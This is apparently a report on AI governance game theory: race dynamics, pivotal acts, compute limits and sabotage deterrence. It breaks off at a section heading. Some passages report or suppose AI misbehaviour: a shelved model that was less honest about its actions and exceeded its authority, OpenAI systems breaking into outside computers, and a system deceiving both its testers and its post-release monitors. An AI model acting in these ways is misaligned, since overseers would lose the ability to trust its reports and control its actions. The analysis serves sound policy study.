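# Can any single intervention be decisive in AI development? What the interaction of developers, states, firms and users implies

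## The actors, their incentives and what "decisive" means

AI governance is the study and practice of steering how people build and use artificial intelligence (AI). Much of it concerns advanced AI, meaning systems that match or exceed people at most kinds of intellectual work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) see three dangers in a contest to build such systems first: a country may lose the contest, the contest may lead to war, and people may lose control of the systems. Researchers and officials have proposed many remedies, including technical ones, such as better ways of training a model to do what its makers intend, and political ones, such as a treaty, a licensing law or a limit on computing power.

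An intervention is a deliberate technical or political measure meant to change how AI development turns out. Advocates sometimes present a single intervention as decisive. Whether one could secure a good outcome, in which advanced AI arrives without catastrophe and people can still correct its course, depends heavily on how everyone else responds to it.

### Who shapes AI development

Frontier developers are the companies that build the most capable models, among them Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. They decide what to train, how long to test it and when to sell it. Their leaders say they want AI to be safe, and they also want revenue and investment. Anthropic's annualised revenue (current sales projected over a full year) passed $65 billion by the end of July 2026, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, according to Mint's *Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO*. A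 company that holds a model back gives its rivals time to win over customers, investors and researchers, as the podcast host Rodriguez (2026) explains in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. OpenAI acknowledged this pressure in its safety framework in 2025, stating that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards.

Chip and cloud firms sell or rent out the computing power that every developer needs. They want sales, but states limit whom they may serve. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI rents much of its computing power abroad. If new US licensing rules cut off that access, it expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more, according to people familiar with the company cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*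 (2026).

Publishers of open-weight models let anyone download a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models this way, which has won them users around the world but little money. According to the figures in Rodriguez's *China’s AI runs on American chips* (2026), China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do.

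States want the economic and military benefits of AI, and the United States and China each have reason to fear the other's lead. States can pass laws, license exports, sign contracts or simply ask companies to act. In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer (Stan, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*, 2026). Anthropic shut down all access to models affected by a US restriction on foreign nationals because it could not reliably comply (AFP, *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only*, 2026). How strongly states want to win is less clear than talk of a race implies. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is currently racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, but warn that it may feel compelled to start if Americans keep insisting that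 a race is under way.

Regulators, from national agencies to the attorneys general of US states, write and enforce specific rules. Most governments worry that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere. According to an essay in the legal forum Just Security, written while the European Union's AI Act was still a draft, the tragedy of AI governance is that those with the most leverage have the least interest in regulating, and those with the most interest have the least leverage. Rules also shift advantage among developers. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, objects that small companies, unlike large ones, cannot absorb the fixed costs of compliance.

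Individual voters and users have the least control. Rodriguez notes that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast, but they can act on that view only through elections and pressure on officials. Users want good models at low prices, and developers compete on both. Anthropic, for example, priced its Claude Fable 5.2 about 20% below OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*. Only a few buyers have much influence. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3*, which uses American businesses' expense records, found that 1% of firms account for 80% of spending on OpenAI and Anthropic. Many businesses pay several developers, and switching between models is getting easier.

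### One month of moves and responses

Events in September 2026 show how these actors depend on one another. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and it soon accounted for roughly 13% of business spending on AI, against about 8% for Claude Fable, according to Ramp data reported by Mint. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the whole industry to slow down. A week later Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, according to three sources cited in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). It was also preparing to go public, and some investors had begun to question its position.

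On 28 September OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", in a statement quoted in NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026). It was more persistent than its predecessor, but also less honest about what it had done and more prone to exceed its authority. Anthropic launched a new model, Sonnet 5.5, the same day, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. Mother Jones' *OpenAI cancels its advanced model launch, then heads to lunch with Trump* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general, who had sued OpenAI in June, asked a court to stop the company from developing new products without safety standards approved by a third party. On 29 September the leading developers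 signed a voluntary accord at the White House to police themselves.

Some links in this chain are better supported than others. Customers did move towards Astra when it appeared, and Anthropic considered a response. But nobody has shown that Anthropic timed Sonnet 5.5 to exploit OpenAI's delay. Officials were also reacting at least as much to a series of security incidents in which OpenAI's systems had broken into outside computers. It is unclear whether OpenAI lost any customers because of the delay. Spending on AI by the businesses that Ramp tracks rose by 1.65% in October, to a new peak, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026). But that total covers the whole market and doesn't show which developers gained, and OpenAI was still selling the earlier Astra throughout.

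### The position in December 2026

Anthropic has the most capable model on public sale. On 3 December its Claude Fable 5.2 led the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index with a score of 368 (Raschka, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, 2026). The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level that an Anthropic model had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, trailed by 177 days. The gap varies by skill, and Barry estimates in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that open-weight models are six to seven months behind in cybersecurity. These figures count only public releases, and developers often have stronger models in house. The leading developers say that none of them can slow down alone. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies have signed "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 statement in which they attribute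 this to "intense competitive pressure" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*). At the end of November, Amodei concluded that only a law can ensure that everyone complies (in Ya Libnan, *AI leaders beg*, 2026).

### Two games that look alike

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. A game consists of players, each player's options, and a payoff for each player in every combination of options. A payoff is a single number for how good a result is for that player, counting money, safety and anything else the player cares about. A strategy is dominant if it gives a player a higher payoff than any alternative, whatever the others do. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player gains by changing its own choice alone, though the result can still be bad for every player.

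Two developers, A and B, can each either race or pace. Racing means developing at full speed and accepting less safety work to avoid falling behind. Pacing means holding capability growth to a rate that safety work can match. In each cell below, the first number is A's payoff and the second is B's. The numbers are made up for illustration.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
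| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 3 by pacing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pacing and 1 by racing. Racing is therefore dominant for A, and B's payoffs are the same. Both race and each gets 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if both paced.

We can now change one payoff, lowering the reward for racing ahead of a restrained rival from 4 to 2 for both players. This is reasonable if a developer expects that a system built in haste could also harm its builder, or that a lead would not last.

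| Trust dilemma | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A's best reply is now to pace if its rival paces, since 3 is more than 2, but still to race if its rival races. Neither option is dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both pace and one in which both race. Game theorists also call this game a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a hare alone.

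The difference determines whether promises to pace can work. Suppose that A believes B will pace with probability *p*. In the prisoner's dilemma, pacing brings A an average of 3*p* and racing brings 1 + 3*p*. Racing is better by 1 at every value of *p*, so reassurance about B cannot change A's choice, and A would gain by breaking its own promise to pace. A penalty for racing greater than 1 would change A's choice. In the trust dilemma, pacing still brings 3*p* but racing brings only 1 + *p*, so A does better to pace once *p* exceeds one half. Assurance, for example through inspections or a rival's visible restraint, may then be enough.

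It becomes harder to provide as the number of players grows. Suppose that A has seven rivals, that restraint benefits A only if all seven pace, and that A is 90% confident that each will pace, independently of the others. The chance that all seven pace is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%, just short of the half that A needs. Rendall and colleagues make a related point about what philosophers call the unilateralist's curse, in which any one actor can go ahead, so the least cautious one may determine the outcome for all.

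It is an open question whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma, as Axios says, and some proposals make sense only if they do not. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a pause by a single developer that ends if the others do not follow. In a trust dilemma, such an offer could raise rivals' confidence without losing the developer much ground, but in a one-off prisoner's dilemma rivals would use the time to get ahead. Irving also concedes that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others had followed, and that companies rarely act on such evidence.

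The payoff of 0 for restraint against a racing rival is also in dispute. Chinese developers learn a good deal from American models, for instance by training on their answers (distillation). ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without such help. If that is right, a slower American frontier would slow its followers as well, and a developer that held back would lose less ground than many people assume. If the payoff in the trust dilemma is 0.5 instead of 0, A needs to be only one-third confident in B. However, beliefs about the rival may matter as much as its actual position. According to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, several people in Washington told Qian that a larger lead over China would make them more comfortable with slowing down, but none could say clearly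 how large it would have to be.

### Three tests of decisiveness

"Decisive" can mean at least three things, and an intervention may be decisive in one sense and not in the others.

An intervention is sufficient if it guarantees the good outcome whatever the other actors then do. A village that moves its houses to high ground is safe from the river, however badly the towns upstream manage their dams. Neither developer in the tables has such an option. If B races, A gets at most 1.

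An intervention is tipping if it changes what the other actors choose, so that their choices bring about the rest of the outcome. When Sweden switched its traffic from the left to the right in September 1967, the government did not need to police every driver, because once drivers expected the others to switch, each had their own reason to do the same. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a reliable penalty worth more than 1 for racing is tipping, because both developers can still race but now prefer not to.

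An intervention is necessary if no combination of other measures works without it. Sterile instruments, for example, are necessary for safe surgery but not sufficient. Which interventions are necessary can depend on the game. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, both players will pace only if something changes the payoffs. In the trust dilemma, confidence that the other player will pace may be enough.

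### Why one kind of evidence is not enough

No society has yet gone through the development of AI more capable than people, so there is no direct evidence of which measures work. The literature review *Advanced AI Governance* lists theory, abstract models, wargames and historical case studies among the indirect methods researchers have to use instead, and each has its own weakness.

From here the report moves from the abstract to the concrete, applying the same three tests at each step. Arguments about a single decisive act come first, because they establish what is conceivable. Models of a race follow, first with a single round of choices, then with races that unfold over time and populations of many kinds of actors. These models show what their assumptions imply, but not whether the assumptions are true. Experiments with people and language models test whether players choose as the theory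 predicts, though usually for small stakes. Scenario exercises and surveys add the judgement of experts, who may share the same blind spots. The conduct of developers and states in 2026 is evidence about the real players, but it is a single run of events with nothing to compare it to. Other dangerous technologies offer cases with known outcomes, but the conditions behind them may not recur. For example, according to the essay in Just Security, governments negotiated the International Atomic Energy Agency while the effects of Hiroshima and Nagasaki were still fresh, but AI had produced no comparable shock when the essay appeared.

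## Arguments for and against a single decisive act

The main candidates for a single decisive intervention are an act that stops every rival AI project, a lead so large that nobody can resist whoever holds it, a permanent worldwide limit on hardware and training, and a standing threat to sabotage dangerous projects. Advocates argue for these mostly in essays and strategy papers, so the strength of their case depends much on whether each step of the reasoning holds.

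### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, argues that many actors will become able to build a dangerous system, because AI chips are widespread and researchers keep finding and publishing better algorithms. He expects that two years after the leading actor can build a system able to destroy the world, five others will be able to do the same. In his view, an agreement among the largest actors to hold back would only delay the danger, because over time weaker and weaker actors could build such a system with a shrinking share of the world's computing power.

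Yudkowsky thinks that aligning one system, or making it reliably pursue what people actually want, is not enough. An aligned system at one company does not by itself stop another company from building an unaligned one six months later. He therefore wants the first developer with a powerful, aligned system to use it for a pivotal act, a single action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that would destroy the world. His usual example is burning all GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation. He doesn't advocate this, and offers it only as a rough indication of how much power the act would take. He thinks every act that is strong enough is outside what people are currently willing to discuss.

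He also argues that no weak act will do. People cannot shut down all dangerous AI projects today, because the companies and states behind them would resist and are about as strong as anyone trying to stop them. A system that could overpower those companies and states could also kill everyone if its goals were wrong. Its builders would have to train it on safe tasks and hope that its good behaviour carried over to a dangerous one, which they would have only one chance to get right. Some people who share his outlook have suggested gentler versions, such as using AI to simulate human brains at high speed, so that thousands of copies of the best thinkers could watch the world's AI projects and step in before anything dangerous happened.

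A pivotal act is sufficient by definition, since an act that failed to stop the other projects would not count as one, but it may never be possible to perform one. A developer would have to build a capable enough system before anyone else, align it at the first attempt and then use it only for this purpose. Even then, Barten (2023), in *AI Regulation May Be More Important Than AI Alignment For Existential Safety*, notes that an aligned superintelligence might have to keep melting GPUs, and any later hardware that could run AI, indefinitely, which would be closer to permanent policing than to a single act.

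### Decisive strategic advantage

To do this against the will of governments, a developer or state would need overwhelming power. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* describes it as a position in which even nuclear-armed adversaries could not mount significant resistance. A developer or state with this advantage could stop every other AI project, but could also use its power to rule.

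A lead might grow that large through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, call this the most plausible path to dominance. Suppose two countries are six months apart. If AI capability, however one measures it, doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If recursion shortens the doubling time to one month, the same six-month gap makes the leader 64 times as capable.

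Wildeford and Delaney give several reasons to doubt that such a gap will open. Capabilities may keep growing at a pace others can absorb, as they did from 2022 to 2025. China could also steal the weights of American models. And rival states could probably protect their nuclear forces well enough to strike back. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would let one country impose its will. Scientists need time to validate even a brilliant discovery, and factories to produce new goods.

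The short gaps between the best public models in December 2026 fit this picture, but a steady gap before recursive self-improvement is poor evidence about the gap afterwards. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), which addresses the economic version of the question, leaves open whether an early lead would fade or reinforce itself into lasting dominance.

States' beliefs about whether a single act can be decisive may matter before anyone knows if it can. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the danger lies in an all-out race towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. States would race because they expect the winner to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, even if that expectation is wrong.

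For a good outcome, the holder of a decisive advantage would also need good intentions and a system it could control. Hendrycks and Khoja consider recursion a plausible way to lose that control.

### Worldwide limits on hardware and training

Barten accepts Yudkowsky's premise that people are safe only if nobody can ever build an unaligned powerful AI. But he observes that the leading developers do not appear to be planning a pivotal act. If one of them aligned a superintelligence and did nothing more, careless or malicious people could still run another without precautions, so governments would have to keep the technology from almost everyone. Governments that can do that can also keep it from the leading developers. If they can continue to do so, humanity can survive without solving alignment, though companies may still want to solve it for the economic and medical benefits.

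He sees three ways to reach lasting safety. An aligned AI could perform a pivotal act, governments could regulate hardware or data for as long as necessary, or aligned AIs could manage to defend people against unaligned ones. He allows that there may be other ways and that these three can overlap. He thinks regulation is the most likely to succeed, because he expects attackers to have the advantage over defenders and thinks governments are more likely to coordinate than a developer is to align a superintelligence in time and then stop everyone else.

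A limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. Suppose a treaty caps training at a tenth of the computation that a dangerous model would need today, and better algorithms halve this requirement every year. After a little over three years, developers could train a dangerous model without breaking the treaty, so states would have to keep agreeing to tighter limits. Yudkowsky similarly argues that restraint by the major powers only postpones the deadline unless progress in both hardware and software stops everywhere.

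One reader of Barten's essay argued that a trustworthy AI could defend the world without any ban. If it could do AI research and run industry, it could expand so far, including into space, that a later rogue system would have no hope of matching its resources. It could also find software flaws before attackers did, and stop engineered germs with physical barriers, detection and sterilisation. Barten replied that most people would fear such an AI and want to restrain it, and that an AI aligned with them would have to take those feelings seriously. Another reader worried that a regime able to prevent unauthorised AI for centuries would have to be more stable than any state has ever been, and could use the same surveillance to crush dissent. Barten expects democracy and free expression to survive, since regulators already forbid many industries from doing things they would like to do. Nobody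 in the exchange described an institution that could enforce the ban but could not abuse its powers.

A permanent worldwide limit would be sufficient to prevent a catastrophe from unaligned AI. But it would last only while states chose to enforce it, and today's chip export controls are much narrower. An intervention that persuaded states to adopt a worldwide limit would be tipping. The reader who argued for AI defence suggested that research demonstrating the size of the danger could do this, because they saw doubt about misalignment as the biggest obstacle to a ban. If they are right, alignment research would matter a great deal even under Barten's own plan. Barten disagrees, because in his experience most people readily believe that AI could be misaligned but have trouble believing that it will soon be powerful enough to take over.

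### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that powerful states will threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project as it approaches superintelligence, because the rival could dominate them if it keeps control of its system and would endanger everyone if it loses control. The threatened sabotage ranges from covert interference with training to physical attacks on data centres. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War stand-off in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other could still destroy it in return.

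Such a threat is meant to be tipping. In the prisoner's dilemma from the previous section, a state gets 3 if both sides pace and 4 if it races alone. If the other side detects and disables the racing project with probability *q*, leaving the racer with 1, racing brings an average of 4(1 − *q*) + *q*, or 4 − 3*q*, which is less than 3 once *q* exceeds one third. But if sabotage only reduces the racer's payoff to 3, the same as under mutual pacing, racing brings an average of 4 − *q*. This is never less than 3, so the threat does not deter racing.

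Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, make the same objection in words. Halting an AI programme leaves a state about as badly off as losing it to sabotage, so the state may as well continue and risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat would be useful even against a state determined to race. The state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would leave less for research. If the threats focused on recursion, it would also have reason to choose less dangerous methods. These effects would slow or redirect a race but not prevent it.

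Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat is feasible because AI data centres are too large and hot to hide easily underground, security at most developers is lax, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. Mazarr answers that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. The attacker would also have to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

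States would also have to recognise a dangerous project. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they could. Chips and data centres are the easiest to watch, but they are unreliable measures of progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with a model that needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Breakthroughs may come faster than spies can report them, and developers may spread their work over many sites. Spying is provocative, because a state that watches a rival's project may also be stealing from it.

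Even fairly good intelligence could produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a rival's project has a 5% chance of being dangerous, and analysts flag 90% of dangerous projects and 10% of harmless ones. The chance of a true alarm is then 4.5% (0.05 × 0.9) and the chance of a false one is 9.5% (0.95 × 0.1), so about two alarms in three would be false. Rehman and colleagues feared that the result would be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

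Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made nuclear deterrence work, including a clear red line, a visible attack and weapons that do not launch themselves. They consider four of the seven absent in the case of AI and the other three doubtful. Hendrycks and Khoja object to the comparison because under MAIM a state disables a project before it succeeds, so it does not need to survive a first strike or know who launched one. They also argue that the state does not need exact red lines, since nobody has tested precisely which cyberattack would provoke an American nuclear response. These arguments answer some of the seven points, but detecting a project and acting credibly against it remain problems.

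Deterrence by threat of sabotage also depends on narrow conditions. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), security in AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep models from non-state actors, yet weak enough for rival countries to observe and sabotage the work. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that deterrence works only if the main decision-makers already believe in it, and that progress in hardware and algorithms will probably make it temporary. Even temporary deterrence could give researchers more time to solve the technical problems.

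Supporters of deterrence do not present it as sufficient. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines it with efforts to keep advanced chips out of the wrong hands and to stay competitive, and Hendrycks and Khoja see deterrence as a path to verification and enforceable agreements. Mazarr would instead have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while the United States improved its intelligence, kept up in AI and made its society and infrastructure more resilient.

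### Acting alone or together

The AI researcher Critch (2022) argues in *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* that a company planning a pivotal act would do harm long before carrying it out. It would have to hire people willing to violate other companies' property rights, and outsiders would be reluctant to work with them. As the team grew, its members would start to suspect one another of disloyalty to the plan. Once they had a powerful system, they would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could stop them. Rivals would hear of the plan, for instance from departing staff, and race harder out of fear.

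The trust dilemma can illustrate how large this last effect might be. Suppose that the rival plans to shut everyone else down by force if it wins, and that this lowers the payoff for pacing against a racing rival from 0 to −2. If *p* is the probability that the rival paces, the average payoff is now 5*p* − 2 for pacing and still 1 + *p* for racing. Pacing is now the better choice only if the developer is more than 75% confident that the rival will pace, up from 50%, and the rival's plan gives the developer good reason to be less confident.

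Critch also objects to the assumption that the first developer must do everything itself. Before it reaches AGI, a company will probably develop other surprising capabilities. It could demonstrate these to neutral and influential outsiders, who could then help bring in regulation. Critch agrees that humanity should have ways to disable hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit electromagnetic pulses, but he doesn't want AI developers to build them.

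Two months later Critch proposed aiming for a pivotal process, in which many institutions each bring about part of the necessary change. His example is a much more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters that would shut down equipment running rogue AI. Some companies or states could design the emitters, and others could install them on their own territory. One institution imposing the whole system would be a pivotal act. Critch considers the distributed version safer, because it can happen piece by piece, and easier, because it would alarm fewer people. He does not claim that humanity will manage to coordinate this.

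Yudkowsky replied that the proposal sounds less frightening only because it is vague, and that someone would have to control the emitters, monitor the world's computers and deal with the countries that refused. Another defender of pivotal acts added that each extra participant gives a plan another way to fail, and may slow careful developers while careless ones continue. A reader of Critch's essay pointed out that most people who favour acting alone doubt that anyone can persuade the United Nations or its members in time.

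Some critics reject the idea of a pivotal act because people rarely make complex systems safe with one heroic intervention. Engineers protect a nuclear power plant by intervening at many points and adding layers of defence, so that one failure does not spread. Firefighters may save the plant in an emergency, but most of its safety comes from the earlier work. Defenders answer that the critics' argument rests on a very general heuristic that gives no guidance about its exceptions. They argue that the arrival of AGI would be a new kind of event, and that relying too heavily on the heuristic could be fatal.

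The heuristic may fail here, as the defenders say, but that is no reason to expect a single act to succeed. Their confidence comes mainly from two other beliefs, that AI capabilities will jump sharply at some point and that catastrophe is very likely if nobody takes drastic action. People who expect smoother change see more chances to influence the outcome. One critic suggested, for example, that developers may find alignment more commercially useful as their systems grow more powerful, though he did not think this would be enough. He put the chance that a planned pivotal act will be the solution at 2 to 5%. A defender argued that even at 10%, making the subject taboo would be a mistake.

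Another commenter on Critch's essay argues that the less technical ability a strategy has, the more political ability it needs, and vice versa. Someone who could build an aligned superintelligence alone would need no political support, and a leader whom the whole world obeyed would need no technical skill. Neither case is plausible, so a realistic strategy needs both abilities.

### Chains and barriers

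Much of this disagreement is about how the parts of AI risk combine. Suppose that a good outcome requires four conditions: the leading developers align their systems, states enforce common rules, nobody steals the most dangerous models, and inspectors can detect cheating. If each condition holds with probability 0.8, independently of the others, all four hold with probability 0.8⁴, or about 0.41.

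The same four numbers could instead describe barriers, any one of which is enough to prevent catastrophe. The chance that all four fail is 0.2 to the fourth power, so the chance of safety is about 0.998.

| Change | Chain (all four must hold) | Barriers (one is enough) |
|---|---|---|
| None, each at 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.998 |
| One made certain | 0.51 | 1 |
| All four raised to 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.99999 |

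In the chain, making one condition certain helps much less than improving all four, and even making three certain gives an overall probability of only 0.80. The exception is when one condition is much less likely than the others. If three conditions each have a probability of 0.95 and the fourth has 0.1, the probability that all four hold is 0.09, and making the fourth certain raises it to 0.86.

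A single perfect barrier is sufficient in the strict sense, but it matters most when the other barriers are poor. If four independent barriers each hold with probability 0.2, the chance that at least one holds is 0.59, and adding a perfect barrier raises it to 1. If each holds with probability 0.8, the chance is already 0.998, so a perfect barrier adds little.

In Yudkowsky's argument, the world avoids catastrophe only if every developer of dangerous AI avoids causing one. If ten developers each have a 95% chance of doing so, all ten succeed with probability 0.60. A pivotal act would remove the risk from every developer after the first, but it works only if the developer attempting it is first, aligns its system and uses it well. If each of these has a probability of 0.8, the act succeeds with probability 0.51, and letting all ten developers proceed would be safer. With 30 developers, the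 chance that all avoid catastrophe falls to 0.21, and the act becomes the safer option. The numbers are invented, but the case for acting alone gets stronger as the number of dangerous developers grows and weaker as the act gets harder.

*Every point of intervention*, a forum post from December 2025, starts from the barrier structure. It imagines a disaster that requires five events, each with probability 0.9, giving the disaster a probability of about 0.59. Preventing any one event would be enough, which seems to favour concentrating all effort on one. But the post recommends spreading effort across many, because each event can usually happen in several ways. For instance, any of several funders might pay for a research group, and several groups might reach the same result.

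Suppose each event can happen by three independent routes, each with a probability of about 0.54, so the probability of each event is about 0.9. Closing one route to a single event lowers the probability of disaster from 0.59 to 0.51. Closing one route to each of the five events lowers it to 0.30. Closing all three routes to a single event would still prevent the disaster, but the last route is often much harder to close than the first.

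The post also warns against trusting the figure of 0.59, because anyone can make a disaster look less likely by dividing it into more events that must all occur. Multiplying the probabilities is wrong if the events are linked. If campaigners cannot convince major governments to ban AGI research, for example, they are probably less likely to convince the researchers to stop.

Links of this kind can completely change the value of an intervention. Suppose one hidden cause governs all four conditions in the table, so that either all of them hold, with probability 0.8, or all of them fail. The chain then holds with probability 0.8 instead of 0.41, but making one condition certain adds nothing, because the other three still fail together. All four barriers fail 20% of the time instead of 0.16%. AI capability could be such a cause. A system able to deceive the people who test it could probably also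 deceive those who monitor it after release, so two defences that look separate would fail for the same reason. A perfect barrier would still be enough, but only if it did not depend on the hidden cause.

*Every point of intervention* recommends treating such a correlation as a sign that there may be a deeper place to intervene. One funder may support several of the groups that need to stop, or people may not feel that the danger is real. Changing either would be a tipping intervention, because its success would depend on what the researchers and governments then decided to do.

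## One-shot models of the race

Whether an intervention is decisive depends on what the other actors want and what they expect of one another. To build a game-theoretic model, the modeller has to specify both. In the simplest models, each actor chooses once, without seeing the others' choices, and the modeller looks for an equilibrium.

### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so the winner is the team with the highest capability minus safety. A winner with a safety level of 0.7 builds an AI that works with probability 0.7 and causes a disaster with probability 0.3.

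A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. Here *e* is enmity: at 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. μ determines how much skill matters. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score, which matters a lot if capabilities differ by 0.5 and little if they differ by 10.

If no team knows how capable any team is, itself included, all *n* teams choose the same safety level *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a small ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, because the winner's AI avoids disaster with probability *s*, and a team values its own success *e* more than a rival's. But the cut also makes a disaster more likely by ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop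 cutting when the gain, ε*se*/μ, equals the loss, ε/*n*, which gives *s* = μ/(*en*). If this exceeds 1, teams take every precaution.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve the game for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. For μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
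|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Risk rises with the number of teams, the enmity between them, and how much they know about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. When all capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the runner-up is close. With enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of only 0.3.

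Adding teams or making their capabilities public can sometimes lower the risk. If teams know only their own capability, μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 4.7% with two teams but 4.0% with five, because a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. With two teams, μ of 1 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if all capabilities are public.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and reducing enmity, for instance by sharing technology. In their model, reducing enmity can tip the outcome. When five teams know nothing about capabilities, the chance of disaster is 60% at enmity 1 and zero at 0.4 or below, even though each team could still cut corners. But teams in the model cannot decline to build, and disaster can never be worse for them than a hated rival's success, so the model leaves open whether fear of disaster could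 stop a race.

### Splitting the industry

The number of firms may add to the danger, whatever their attitudes. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of building AGI first, while safety makes catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in catastrophe.

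When there are more than a critical number of firms, all of them race, even though each expects AGI to harm it more than it helps. Suppose that AGI ends in catastrophe with probability 0.3 whoever builds it, that a catastrophe gives every firm a payoff of −3, and that safe AGI gives its builder 1 and the others nothing. Building it is worth 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 on average, so a firm without rivals would do better not to build. But if a rival is about to build it, staying out is worth −0.9, so the firm loses less by building it first. Dziuda makes this argument in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Her co-author Bueno de Mesquita adds that a firm in this position may sincerely want regulation that binds everyone, which would explain why some executives warn about AI while investing billions in it.

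The effect of limiting computing power also depends on the critical number. Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms, it also makes AGI safer, because the firms spend some of the additional resources on safety, but with many firms it makes AGI more dangerous. A cap on computing power could therefore make AGI more dangerous in a concentrated industry. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

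One firm's restraint can also be tipping in this model. If a firm credibly commits to moving slowly, its rivals have less reason to hurry and should slow down as well. They respond this way because speed is a matter of degree here, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma the rival races in any case. Making the commitment credible is difficult. OpenAI's 2025 safety framework leaves the company free to follow a less careful competitor, so it is much weaker than the commitment the model requires.

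### Racing or pausing

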